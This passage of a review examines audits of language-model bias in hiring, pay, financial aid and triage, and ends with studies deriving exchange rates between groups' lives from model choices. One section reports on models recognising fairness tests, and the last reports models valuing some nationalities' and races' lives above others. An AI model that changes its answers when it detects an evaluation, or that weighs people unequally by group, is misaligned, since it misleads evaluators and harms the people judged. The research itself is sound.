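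Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, ran a similar comparison using names instead of stated race. They had ten open models released in 2025 or later each choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, with names taken from Kline and colleagues' field experiment. On average, post-training shifted the models toward Black applicants by about 1.5 percentage points and toward women by about 1.1.

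A few models account for most of these shifts. The base version of Gemma 3 favored white names by 7.1 points, and Granite 4's favored them by 6.5. After post-training, Gemma was nearly neutral and Granite favored Black names by 1.0 point. These two models fit the first half of the hypothesis well, since post-training removed their preference for white names. Across the other eight models, the average race shift is close to zero and not significant. The gender shift falls to 0.5 points without Nemotron Nano 3, whose advantage for women rose from 3.3 points to 9.8.

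In both studies, post-training made models less favorable to at least one group that faces discrimination. In Bone and colleagues' audit, it made models 3.6 points less likely to choose older applicants. This shift appeared in eight of the ten models and was more consistent than the shifts for race and gender. Wang and colleagues found that post-training more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates.

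Wang and colleagues looked for a cause in the post-training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developer publishes all its training data. Among about 110,000 safety-related examples, disability was mentioned only slightly less often than gender or race. But examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. Perhaps models learn to favor the groups whose equality their training examples support most often. The evidence is a correlation across three groups in one model's data, and the researchers didn't retrain the model with different examples to see whether its decisions changed.

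Both studies used recent models, so they can't show how post-training changed between 2023 and 2026. Testing that part of the hypothesis would require giving the same prompt to base and post-trained versions of models from several generations. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023, are still available in both versions. If Gao and colleagues are right, the base models should favor white names in every generation, while the shift from post-training should be small in 2023, large in 2024 and smaller again by 2026. If the base models changed direction, the training text would be the more likely cause.

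Bone and colleagues used checkpoints saved during Olmo's post-training to trace the growing bias against older applicants to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. The same method could show when the race and gender gaps appear and so help narrow down the cause further.

### What developers test before release

Developers could answer some of these questions with their own data, but two 2026 system cards, the safety reports released with new models, contain no resume test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ).

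BBQ is a benchmark of questions that invite a stereotype. In one example, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organize a book club, and the model must say which of them was forgetful. The correct answer is "unknown" unless the text gives enough information to tell. Mythos 5.1 scored 100% on the ambiguous questions and 89.9% on the rest. Its bias score on the second set was −0.91%, so its errors leaned slightly away from stereotypes.

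Such a result reveals little about hiring. Every BBQ question has a correct answer, and "unknown" is always an option. With a single resume, either yes or no can be reasonable, and a gap between groups appears only across thousands of decisions. A model could score perfectly on BBQ and still favor one group's names by 3 points.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 has one bias test, which measures what the company calls first-person fairness. The user gives a typically male or female name and makes a request, such as for a fairytale. GPT-4o then rates whether the answers to men and women differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. The test uses more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI selected because GPT-4o-mini gave unusually biased answers to them. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* describes a broader version with four racial and ethnic groups and 66 tasks. Both versions vary the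 user's name, not the names of applicants a recruiter asks the model to screen.

Anthropic ran a closer test on Claude 2.0 in 2023, with 70 scenarios that included job offers. Results from the same scenarios for each later Claude model would show whether the models' preferences grew and then shrank, as the hypothesis predicts.

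## What an average gap hides across occupations and employers

A model can favor men for some jobs and women for others by similar amounts, which leaves an overall gap close to zero. Gao and colleagues averaged each model's gaps over thousands of postings, so even models that looked neutral might treat groups differently in particular jobs. Two studies from 2026, one testing language models on invented resumes and the other examining a commercial hiring tool's recommendations about real applicants, found patterns that would not show up in an average.

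### Models that write resumes and then screen them

*Automating inequality?*, a Bocconi University study published in PNAS in November 2026, examines what happens when applicants use a language model to write a resume and employers use one to screen it. The researchers had six models write 35,280 resumes for 98 US occupations, with the candidate's gender assigned at random in the prompt, and then had models score the candidates and recommend pay. Antipov (2026), in a news report on the study titled *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the six as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2.

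The preregistered plan for *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024) included a third version of the prompt that didn't state a gender. Such a baseline can help show whether a gap comes from higher scores for one gender or lower scores for the other.

In occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men. Where women hold more than 80%, they scored higher by about the same amount. Across all occupations, the gap nearly disappeared. In a simulated first round of screening, women applying to the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass.

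Part of the difference came from the resumes themselves. The models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. After removing names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, the researchers trained a classifier to guess which gender the model had been writing for. It was right 81% of the time, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time if both genders were equally common. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes that this figure applies to the generated text and doesn't measure how well an employer could identify gender from a real resume.

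The rest came from the screening. Scores also changed when the researchers changed only the stated gender on a finished resume. This part of the study resembles a name-based audit, whereas in the main experiment the resume's wording varied along with the gender.

Giving the models details of a candidate's education and experience made the resumes less stereotyped, but the bias in scoring remained. Asking for gender neutrality changed little. According to SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, an instruction to favor women raised their scores by more than 20%, regardless of occupation.

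### Whether canceling gaps explain the earlier conflicts

One of those experts, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, suggests that the cancellation explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. It could explain some of the conflict, since two audits of the same model would get different averages if one included more male-dominated jobs. But it can't explain why women were favored in all 70 of Rozado's professions, or why GPT-3.5 scored women higher even in jobs with few female workers.

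Both patterns are possible if a model has two separate tendencies, one to favor a gender across all jobs and another to favor whichever gender is more common in the occupation. For example, the second tendency might lower women's scores by 2.7% in the most male-dominated jobs and raise them by 2.7% in the most female-dominated ones. If the model has no general gender preference, women score lower than men in the first group and higher in the second, as in the PNAS study. If the model also raises women's scores by 3% in all jobs, their advantage becomes 0.3% in the first group and 5.7% in the second. Women then score higher in every job, with a larger lead in female-dominated ones, which is roughly what Rozado found.

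A shrinking general preference for women could therefore turn Rozado's pattern into the newer one. That would fit the smaller gender gaps that Gao and colleagues found in recent models. The change in the Bocconi project's results fits less well. In a seminar abstract with the same title as the plan, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported that models discriminated against women, especially in male-dominated occupations. The published average is near zero, which is a shift in women's favor. All six models in the published study came out after that seminar, so the shift may reflect different models.

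Carrasco Farré recommends auditing each occupation separately. This would catch gaps that cancel out in the average, but it needs far more data. The PNAS study had 360 resumes per occupation, or 60 from each model. Running 98 separate tests would also produce about five results significant at the 5% level even if no occupation had a real gap. Grouping occupations by their share of women, as in the results above, reduces both problems but could still hide differences within a group.

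### Pay recommendations did not cancel out

When the prompt stated the candidate's gender, the models suggested paying women 1.6% less on average than comparable men, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps between men and women, the difference reached about $186. Carrasco Farré notes that the average difference is far smaller than the actual gender pay gap.

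The researchers also tried signaling gender with a name. In the occupations with large pay gaps, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women, but GPT 5.4 tended to suggest higher pay for them. A result for stated gender therefore doesn't always hold when a name signals gender, even within one study.

An average across models can also mislead, because one model can account for most of it. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), four models recommended salary targets for candidates with male or female names. All four recommended more for men, by an average of $5,820, but the gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for a Claude model. Each model answered 20,000 queries, so the average without the Claude model would be about $2,500.

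Gerszberg and colleagues also found modest overall gaps in hiring and pay, but large differences between models. Some models were up to three times as likely to hire women as men, and some offered women only about 89 cents for each dollar they offered men.

### Four million real applications

Bommasani, Bana, Creel and colleagues (2026) studied how a hiring tool treated 3.4 million real applicants, who submitted 4 million applications for 1,700 positions at about 150 employers. All the employers used the same vendor. As the researchers explain in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the vendor's machine learning models make predictions about each applicant and label them "recommend" or "do not recommend". The employer uses the label to help decide whom to advance.

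The study examined a prediction system and is not a name-based audit of a language model. The researchers compared the recommendations that different racial groups received, without changing anyone's application.

To decide which differences were large enough to flag, they used the four-fifths rule. US agencies adopted this rule of thumb in 1978 to identify hiring practices with a possible adverse impact, meaning that they select one group at a substantially lower rate than another. It divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group:

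impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

A ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact. If a model advances 50% of white applicants and 47% of Black applicants, the ratio is 47 / 50 = 0.94, so a 3-point gap easily passes. The same gap fails when the model is much stricter:

| Example | Higher rate | Lower rate | Gap in points | Ratio | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
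| Invented, lenient screener | 50% | 47% | 3.0 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Invented, stricter screener | 15% | 12% | 3.0 | 0.80 | Just |
| Invented, very strict screener | 10% | 7% | 3.0 | 0.70 | No |
| Kline and colleagues' employers | 25.1% (white) | 23.0% (Black) | 2.1 | 0.92 | Yes |
| Bertrand and Mullainathan's employers | 9.65% (white) | 6.45% (Black) | 3.2 | 0.67 | No |
| GPT-4o in Karvonen and Marks's strictest setting, under one instruction | 12.6% (Black) | 6.3% (white) | 6.3 | 0.50 | No |

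A gap fails the four-fifths rule when the higher selection rate is less than five times the gap. The 4.8-point disadvantage for women in the PNAS simulation would fail if fewer than 24% of the men passed.

Bommasani and colleagues found no adverse impact when they pooled all the vendor's recommendations, but they found it in many positions when they examined each one separately. About 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to at least one position where their group's adverse impact ratio was below 0.8.

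That doesn't mean the tool wrongly rejected 26% of Black applicants, because it recommended many of the people who applied to those positions and would have turned down others whatever their race. The researchers estimate that 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the tool had recommended them at the same rate as the most favored group. That is 1% of all applications in the study, but a larger share of those from Black and Asian candidates.

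As with the embedding models' shortlists, chance alone can push a ratio below 0.8. Chance has less effect in large applicant pools, and the positions in the study averaged about 2,350 applications each.

When employers all use the same vendor's tool, the same weakness in an application can also count against a person each time they apply, whereas employers deciding independently would each give the person a fresh chance. Bommasani and colleagues report that some applicants were rejected everywhere they applied. This pattern can affect only people who apply more than once. With 4 million applications from 3.4 million people, at most about 18% of applicants applied more than once.

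### How pooling can hide a disadvantage in every job

Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. Pooling can also hide a disadvantage that exists in every job, if groups apply for different jobs. In this invented example, white applicants have the higher rate in both:

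| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 810 of 1,800 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Finance | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 840 of 2,000 (42%) | Black applicants ahead |

The tool recommends a larger share of Black applicants overall because most of them applied for the warehouse job, where it recommends a larger share of applicants of either race. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It can't occur in a matched name-based audit, where both groups apply for the same jobs with the same resumes. There, an average near zero can hide gaps in individual jobs only if the tool favors one group for some jobs and the other group for others.

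### A name effect and a difference in outcomes

Name-based audits, which Gaebler and colleagues call correspondence experiments, isolate the effect of the name. In a real applicant pool, work history, education and place of residence may also differ between groups, and a hiring tool can respond to any of them.

Suppose a tool recommends 50% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants. If the Black applicants had submitted the same applications under white names, it would have recommended 40% of them. The 12-point difference in outcomes then has two parts:

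difference in outcomes = (50 − 40) + (40 − 38) = 10 + 2 points

The name accounts for 2 points of the gap, and other differences between the applications account for the other 10. A name-based audit using the Black applicants' files would find only the 2-point gap, even though the overall ratio of 38 to 50 is 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule.

The other 10 points might reflect qualifications the job requires, or features that matter little for the job but vary by race, such as a particular neighborhood or college. Neither the audit nor the four-fifths rule can distinguish between these explanations.

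The two measures can even show gaps in opposite directions. If the name effect favored Black applicants by 2 points instead, the tool would recommend 42% of them, still well below the 50% for white applicants. Studies have found that many chat models slightly favor Black names and that a hiring tool recommended Black applicants less often for many positions. These findings don't contradict each other, because both could be true of a single system.

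### Both directions can be unlawful

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against employment discrimination, covers both kinds of gap. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. A name effect can be evidence of disparate treatment, but a court would still have to decide whether an employer that relied on a model acted with intent. Disparate impact means using an apparently neutral practice that disproportionately screens out one group. An employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

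An employer that rejects one applicant because of race can be liable for disparate treatment even if its overall selection rates are nearly equal, so passing the four-fifths rule doesn't make a hiring process lawful. Failing the rule doesn't prove a violation either.

The law also protects majority groups. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman claimed that she had lost a promotion, and later her existing position, to gay colleagues. The lower courts ruled against her because she had not provided the extra evidence they required from majority-group plaintiffs, which was that the employer tended to discriminate against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement and sent the case back without deciding whether the department had discriminated. A white or male applicant who sues over a model's preference for Black or female names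 therefore must meet the same standard as anyone else.

The best-known US lawsuit over AI screening, *Mobley v. Workday*, has so far centered on age. Derek Mobley sued the software company in 2023, claiming that its screening tools had discriminated against him when he applied for jobs with its customers. In May 2025, a federal court in California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must opt into. More than 15,000 had joined by November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them, although it told the court in 2025 that it could identify an applicant's score if the customer consented. The company also says the plaintiffs have obtained no applicant data from its customers. Without it, they would struggle to show either a name effect or a difference in outcomes.

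## Whether the form of the question decides the direction

GPT-3.5 most often picked white women when it had to choose one of eight candidates, but it suggested lower salaries for them than for white men when it considered one candidate at a time. Audits might therefore disagree mainly because they use different question formats. Lukk (2026) proposed this explanation in *FairFund-Bench* and tested it on requests for financial aid. Two months later, Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same effect in hiring, lending and medical triage and did not find it. Their result rules out some large effects but not small ones, which other recent studies have found.

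### Requests for aid in three formats

Lukk wrote 75 appeals by hand, in which people ask for help with medical bills, rent or education costs, and used names to signal race and gender. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among several claimants. The direction of the race gap depended on the format:

| Compared with white claimants | Rated alone | Ranked side by side |
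|---|---|---|
| Black claimants | 0.09 points higher | No clear difference |
| Hispanic claimants | 0.06 points higher | 0.044 places lower (not significant) |
| Asian claimants | 0.05 points higher | 0.067 places lower |

Only the result for Asian claimants clearly reverses, and the gap is small, at 0.067 places, equivalent to dropping one place in every 15 rankings. The reason for needing help mattered far more than the name. When the models divided the money, people whose hardship had an outside cause received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused theirs.

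The division of money also depended on how obvious the comparison was. In transparent prompts, the appeals were identical except for the names, and the median model split the money equally every time. In disguised prompts, each claimant also described a different situation, and the median model split the money equally in 2% of race comparisons. The average race gap rose from $36 to $121, and the average gender gap from $25 to $102.

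These dollar figures don't show direction. A model that gave Black claimants $100 more than white claimants would count the same as one that gave them $100 less. Chance also inflates these averages. Random variation can't add to the gap when the model splits the money equally, but it can when the appeals vary, so the disguised gap would probably be larger even if names had no effect. Lukk did not include a version with four names from the same group, which would have shown how much of the $121 was noise.

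### How a disguised test isolates the name

A disguised prompt never compares two identical appeals, so a single answer reveals nothing about the effect of a name. The effect becomes measurable across a set of prompts that pairs every group with every situation. For race, Lukk used sets of four:

| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, situation 1 | Black, situation 2 | Hispanic, situation 3 | Asian, situation 4 |
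| 2 | Black, situation 3 | White, situation 4 | Asian, situation 1 | Hispanic, situation 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, situation 4 | Asian, situation 3 | White, situation 2 | Black, situation 1 |
| 4 | Asian, situation 2 | Hispanic, situation 1 | Black, situation 4 | White, situation 3 |

Each group appears once in each situation and once in each position. Suppose that the amount a claimant receives is the sum of a situation effect (s), a position effect (p) and a group effect (g). The totals over the four prompts are:

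white total = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄) + (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) + 4 × g(white)

Black total = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄) + (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) + 4 × g(Black)

Subtracting one total from the other and dividing by four leaves only the difference between the group effects. If the effect of a name varies by situation, this difference is an average across the situations.

The method fails if the groups don't get equally strong applications, as Vohra and Ravikiran discovered in a side test. When they reworded the instructions for rating job applications, Black names averaged 3.01 out of 5 and white names 3.43. But their schedule had accidentally paired the Black names with weaker applications, and the gap disappeared when they compared the groups on the same applications.

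### Why format explains the earlier conflicts poorly

Lukk bases this argument partly on a table of eight earlier audits with conflicting results. Lukk proposes that each audit used one format and mistook its effect for a general property of the models. If models favor minorities when rating candidates one at a time but penalize some groups when comparing them side by side, two sound audits of the same model could reach opposite conclusions.

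The audits in the table don't fit this pattern well. Six of the eight showed the models only one person at a time. Two of these six, by Gaebler and colleagues and by Tamkin and colleagues, found an advantage for women and minorities. The other four, including those by Armstrong and colleagues and by Salinas de León and colleagues, found a penalty. Side-by-side comparison can't have caused that penalty, because these audits didn't use it.

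For gender, the pattern is reversed in some hiring experiments, including Rozado's audit, where forced choices enlarged the advantage for women. Lukk's experiment shows that format can change the measured direction for at least one group, but not that format caused the earlier disagreements.

### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five current models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, and the open models Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. They used 12 applications in each field and paired each application with the same 40 names that Lukk used. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked sets of four. For each field and format, the study planned four comparisons: Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants each against white applicants, and women against men. None of the 36 comparisons was significant after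 correction.

The hiring results for Black and white names were:

| Format | Estimated gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | Favors Black names by 0.047 points | Black names by 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Yes or no | Favors white names by 0.2 percentage points | White names by 0.5 to Black names by 0.2 |
| Disguised ranking, with extra data | Favors Black names by 0.008 places | White names by 0.044 to Black names by 0.060 |

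The rating advantage may well be real. It has the same direction as Lukk's, is about half the size, and appeared in four of the five models. Lending applications showed nearly the same advantage, 0.045 points, but triage cases showed almost none. In an exploratory test with two models, the hiring advantage fell from 0.075 points to 0.009 when the models could reason before answering.

The callback gap is close to zero, but names had little chance to change the decisions in this test. With 12 applications, ten names per race and five models, each race received about 600 hiring decisions, so a gap of 0.2 points is a single decision. The narrow confidence interval also suggests that the models gave almost every application the same answer whatever the name. That could easily happen if few of the 12 applications were close to the cut-off. Gao and colleagues used thousands of profiles and found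 that Qwen3.5-397B, one of the five models, favored Black names by 1.04 points.

### What a null result can rule out

A result that isn't significant may mean there is no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. An equivalence test helps separate these possibilities. The researcher chooses a margin, the smallest effect worth worrying about, and checks whether the data exclude effects of that size in both directions. At the usual 5% level, this requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside the margin.

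Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk's results: 0.067 places for rankings and 0.090 points for ratings. The intervals for Black names in hiring are approximately:

ranking: 0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027, or −0.036 to 0.052 places

rating: 0.047 ± 1.645 × 0.023, or 0.009 to 0.085 points

Both fit inside their margins, though the second barely does. The ratings therefore suggest an advantage that is probably above zero but smaller than the one Lukk found. For rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran report that any penalty is at most 0.052 places, which is the end of the interval farther from zero. But positive values appear to favor Black names, so the limit on a penalty is closer to 0.036.

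The ranking bound has several limits. The researchers disclose that they quintupled the sample after seeing the first estimate, because the original was too small to exclude a penalty of 0.067 places. They didn't enlarge the samples for lending and triage, where the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places. The margin came from Lukk's penalty for Asian names, but the bound applies to Black names, which had no clear ranking penalty in Lukk's experiment. The most direct test, of Asian names in hiring rankings, is much less precise.

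Planted disparities are another way to check a null result. The researchers add a gap of known size to the data and see whether their analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings:

| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

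The analysis clearly detected the two larger gaps but couldn't distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The effects in dispute are about the size of the smaller gaps.

Planting a gap tests the statistics, but not whether the applications were similar enough for names to matter. Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings mixed applications of four quality levels, so probably few were close enough for a name to change their order. Lukk's disguised prompts used situations that were meant to be roughly interchangeable, so a name could more easily change the ranking. This difference might explain the conflicting results just as well as the change from aid to hiring does.

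Vohra and Ravikiran also reran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 places lower than white claimants, and Black claimants scored 0.193 points higher when rated alone. Both differences are in the same direction as Lukk's, but both confidence intervals include zero. The effect may be specific to the aid requests, but this evidence is too weak to show that.

### Whether models recognize the test

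Models may split money equally in transparent prompts because they recognize a test of bias, as Lukk suggests, or because equal treatment is the obvious answer when two appeals are identical. To separate these explanations, Vohra and Ravikiran added sets in which all four names came from the same group and the applications differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. The models, which could declare ties, tied every set of identical applications under names from four races but none of the disguised sets. They also tied every same-group set, so ties are not a special response to race.

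The researchers then showed each model its earlier prompt in a new session and asked what the prompt was for. They measured evaluation awareness in two ways, with a list of possible answers and with an open question:

| What the prompt contained | Picked "fairness test" from a list | Described a fairness test unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, names from four races | 100% | 89% |
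| Same application, different hobbies or neighborhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names from four races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The list evidently suggested the answer, since models picked "fairness test" for 74% of varied sets that didn't compare demographic groups. Answers to the open question are more reliable, and they indicate that models readily recognize a transparent comparison but rarely a disguised one. However, models recognized the hobby comparisons as often as the racial ones, so the experiment can't show whether the ties resulted from identical content or from awareness of a test.

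When the prompt contained a single application, no model called it a fairness test without being asked. Recognizing the test is therefore unlikely to explain small gaps between groups in audits that show one plain resume at a time. It could still matter when prompts warn against discrimination, which these didn't. Even if a model later describes a prompt as a fairness test, it may not have recognized the test while answering, or recognizing it may not have changed the answer.

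The order of the candidates had at least as much influence as their names. Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the difference is within the margin of error. Position bias can also favor the second candidate. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open models on resumes for jobs in India. All four picked the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first.

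### Forced choices between stated identities

In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, a benchmark from November 2026, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found a demographic preference in all six models they tested. Its 150 hiring scenarios describe two candidates with identical qualifications and state their demographics directly instead of using names. One candidate is a white man or woman, and the other belongs to a marginalized racial group and often also differs in gender or age. The prompt asks who should get the job or interview and tells the model to select one person.

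An answer counts as +1 if it favors the white candidate and −1 if it favors the marginalized candidate. Answers that favor neither don't count. When the white candidate came first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged +0.68, which looks like a strong preference for white candidates. With the order reversed, it averaged −0.91. Combining the two separates demographics from position:

demographic part = (0.68 − 0.91) / 2 ≈ −0.11

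position part = (0.68 + 0.91) / 2 ≈ 0.80

Most of the apparent preference was for whichever candidate was presented first. The remaining preference was demographic and favored the marginalized candidate in all six models. Scores ranged from −0.11 to −0.58, which corresponds to choosing the marginalized candidate about 56% to 79% of the time. The results can't show how much of this is due to race, because only 25 of the 150 scenarios vary race alone.

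The preference depends heavily on the instruction to select someone. In the hiring, housing and education scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the candidates equally 22% of the time with that instruction and 94% of the time without it. The other five models also treated candidates equally more often without it, between 73% and 100% of the time. This helps reconcile the benchmark with Vohra and Ravikiran's null results, because the models they tested could declare a tie between identical applications and always did. A model that has to break a tie may favor the marginalized candidate, particularly when the prompt states the candidates' identities.

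Bhargava and colleagues also asked models which candidate was likely to be selected. In hiring, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3 usually predicted that the white candidate would be selected. When asked who should be selected, the same models leaned toward the marginalized candidate, once the effect of order was removed. The change in wording reversed the direction, but it also changed the task from recommending a candidate to predicting what employers would do.

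### Scores based on a summary

Hiring software may also use one model to summarize a resume and another to judge the summary. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and three open models write nearly a million summaries of invented resumes with names from eight race and gender groups. Each summary had three sentences of facts about the applicant's experience and a fourth explaining how that experience fit the job. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma then scored a sample of applicants from 1 to 10, using the resume, the full summary or the fourth sentence alone.

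When the models scored the resumes directly, the groups' scores differed significantly. GPT-4o-mini scored Black and Hispanic women highest and white and Asian men lowest. But group accounted for only about 0.11% of the variation in its scores, so a typical group's average was about 0.03 standard deviations (the square root of 0.0011) from the overall average. Vohra and Ravikiran found a hiring advantage of similar size for Black names, 0.04 standard deviations. With 40,000 scores, even a difference this small is statistically significant, so the two studies' results may differ more in significance than in effect size.

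The direction mostly disappeared when the models scored only the fourth sentence. The summaries almost never contained names or gendered pronouns, so the second model had little to indicate an applicant's group. But the scores for individual applicants became less stable. For summaries written by Gemma, the results were:

| Measure | Scoring model | From the resume | From the fourth sentence | From the full summary |
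|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores vary by 2 points or more across the eight names | GPT-4o-mini | 5.4% | 14.0% | 5.9% |
| Scores vary by 2 points or more across the eight names | Gemma | 8.1% | 20.6% | 8.3% |
| Pairs of names with different decisions | GPT-4o-mini | 5.6% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Pairs of names with different decisions | Gemma | 2.9% | 10.2% | 4.4% |

The last two rows assume that an applicant needs a score of at least 6 to pass. If k of the eight versions of a resume pass, k × (8 − k) of the 28 pairs receive different decisions. For example, if seven versions pass and one fails, 7 of the 28 pairs, or 25%, receive different decisions.

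Much of this instability may be random. Nghiem and colleagues also ran the summary prompts twice under the same name. Large changes in the wording of GPT-4o-mini's fourth sentence were about as common between these repeats as between different names. In the open models, they were up to twice as common between different names as between repeats. The comparison of fit scores doesn't adjust for random variation, so it can't show how many of the different decisions are due to names.

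Roy and colleagues saw similar swings in their tests of Indian surnames. They found no significant overall difference between other surnames and those associated with Scheduled Castes and Tribes, which have constitutional protections in India. But DeepSeek scored one version of a surgeon's resume at 30 under the name Rahul Damor and 70 under the name Rahul Tiwari. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates how much individual scores can vary but is not evidence of bias against a group.

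### Why a yes-or-no question can hide a preference

Roy and colleagues also measured how well different formats register real differences between applicants. They removed three required qualifications from a resume for each of 14 jobs. Nemotron-3-Ultra gave the weaker resume a lower score out of 100 for all 14 jobs, but shortlisted it less often for only two. DeepSeek-V4-Pro shortlisted the weaker resume less often for 12.

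If losing three required qualifications doesn't change a model's yes-or-no decision, a slight preference for a name is even less likely to change it. The same preference could still raise an average rating or decide a forced choice between equally qualified candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran's near-zero callback gap is therefore compatible with the small rating advantage they found and with the preferences Bhargava and colleagues found.

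The much larger gaps that Karvonen and Marks found when they added company details and a strict hiring bar need a different explanation. Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts contained neither, so their null results don't show whether current models would still favor Black and female candidates under those conditions.

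## How models rank groups when choosing whose lives to save

Hiring audits infer which groups a model favors from its decisions about applicants. Researchers can also ask a model to choose between groups directly, for example by asking which people it would rather save from a terminal illness. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) calculated from many such choices that GPT-4o treated one Japanese life as equal to about ten American ones. The blogger Arctotherium (2025) then applied the method to race and sex in newer models. Most valued white people's lives far below those of other groups, and all preferred saving women to saving men. Reruns of the nationality and religion tests by other people suggest that the order of the groups is more stable than the ratios, which change a great deal with the wording of the question.

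### From choices to an exchange rate

In each prompt, Mazeika and colleagues described two outcomes, A and B, and asked the model which implied state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer with a single letter. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and showed the options in both orders to cancel out position bias.

To convert the choices into numbers, they fitted a Thurstonian model, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone developed in the 1920s to study human judgments. It gives each outcome a utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the model picks more often. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, the utility is a normal variable with a mean μ and a variance σ²:

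U(x) ~ N(μ(x), σ²(x))

The probability that the model picks x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the observed choices.

Such a scale makes sense only if the choices are reasonably consistent, and in large models they are. For the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples were cycles, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

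The next step compares groups. For each group, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities of saving different numbers of people, N:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here b is the utility of saving one person, and a determines how quickly utility rises with the number saved. Groups that the curve fitted poorly were dropped.

Suppose that a is 0.5 for two countries, and that b is 0 for country A and −1.15 for country B (these numbers are invented). The utilities are:

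| People saved | From country A | From country B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.15 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 1.15 |

Saving one person from A has the same utility as saving ten from B, and saving ten from A has the same utility as saving 100 from B. The exchange rate, the number of lives in B that the fitted utilities treat as equal to one life in A, is therefore ten. When the two curves have the same a, the general formula is:

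exchange rate = exp((b for A − b for B) / a) = exp(1.15 / 0.5) ≈ 10

If a differs between the groups, the rate depends on how many people are at stake, so Mazeika and colleagues combine calculations in both directions.

Even at a rate of ten, the model sometimes chooses B over A. If each variance in the example is 0.5, it picks one person from A over one from B in 87% of its answers, and over five from B in 63%. It is evenly split between one person from A and ten from B.

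The exchange rate also depends on how much the number of people saved affects the model's choices. If a were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the model would still pick one person from A over one from B in 87% of its answers, but the exchange rate would be about 100. A model whose choices depend little on how many people are saved can therefore have a very large exchange rate without a very strong preference between the groups.

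### GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities

Arctotherium lists GPT-4o's order in the original results, from most to least valued:

1. Nigerians
2. Pakistanis
3. Indians
4. Brazilians
5. Chinese
6. Japanese
7. Italians
8. French
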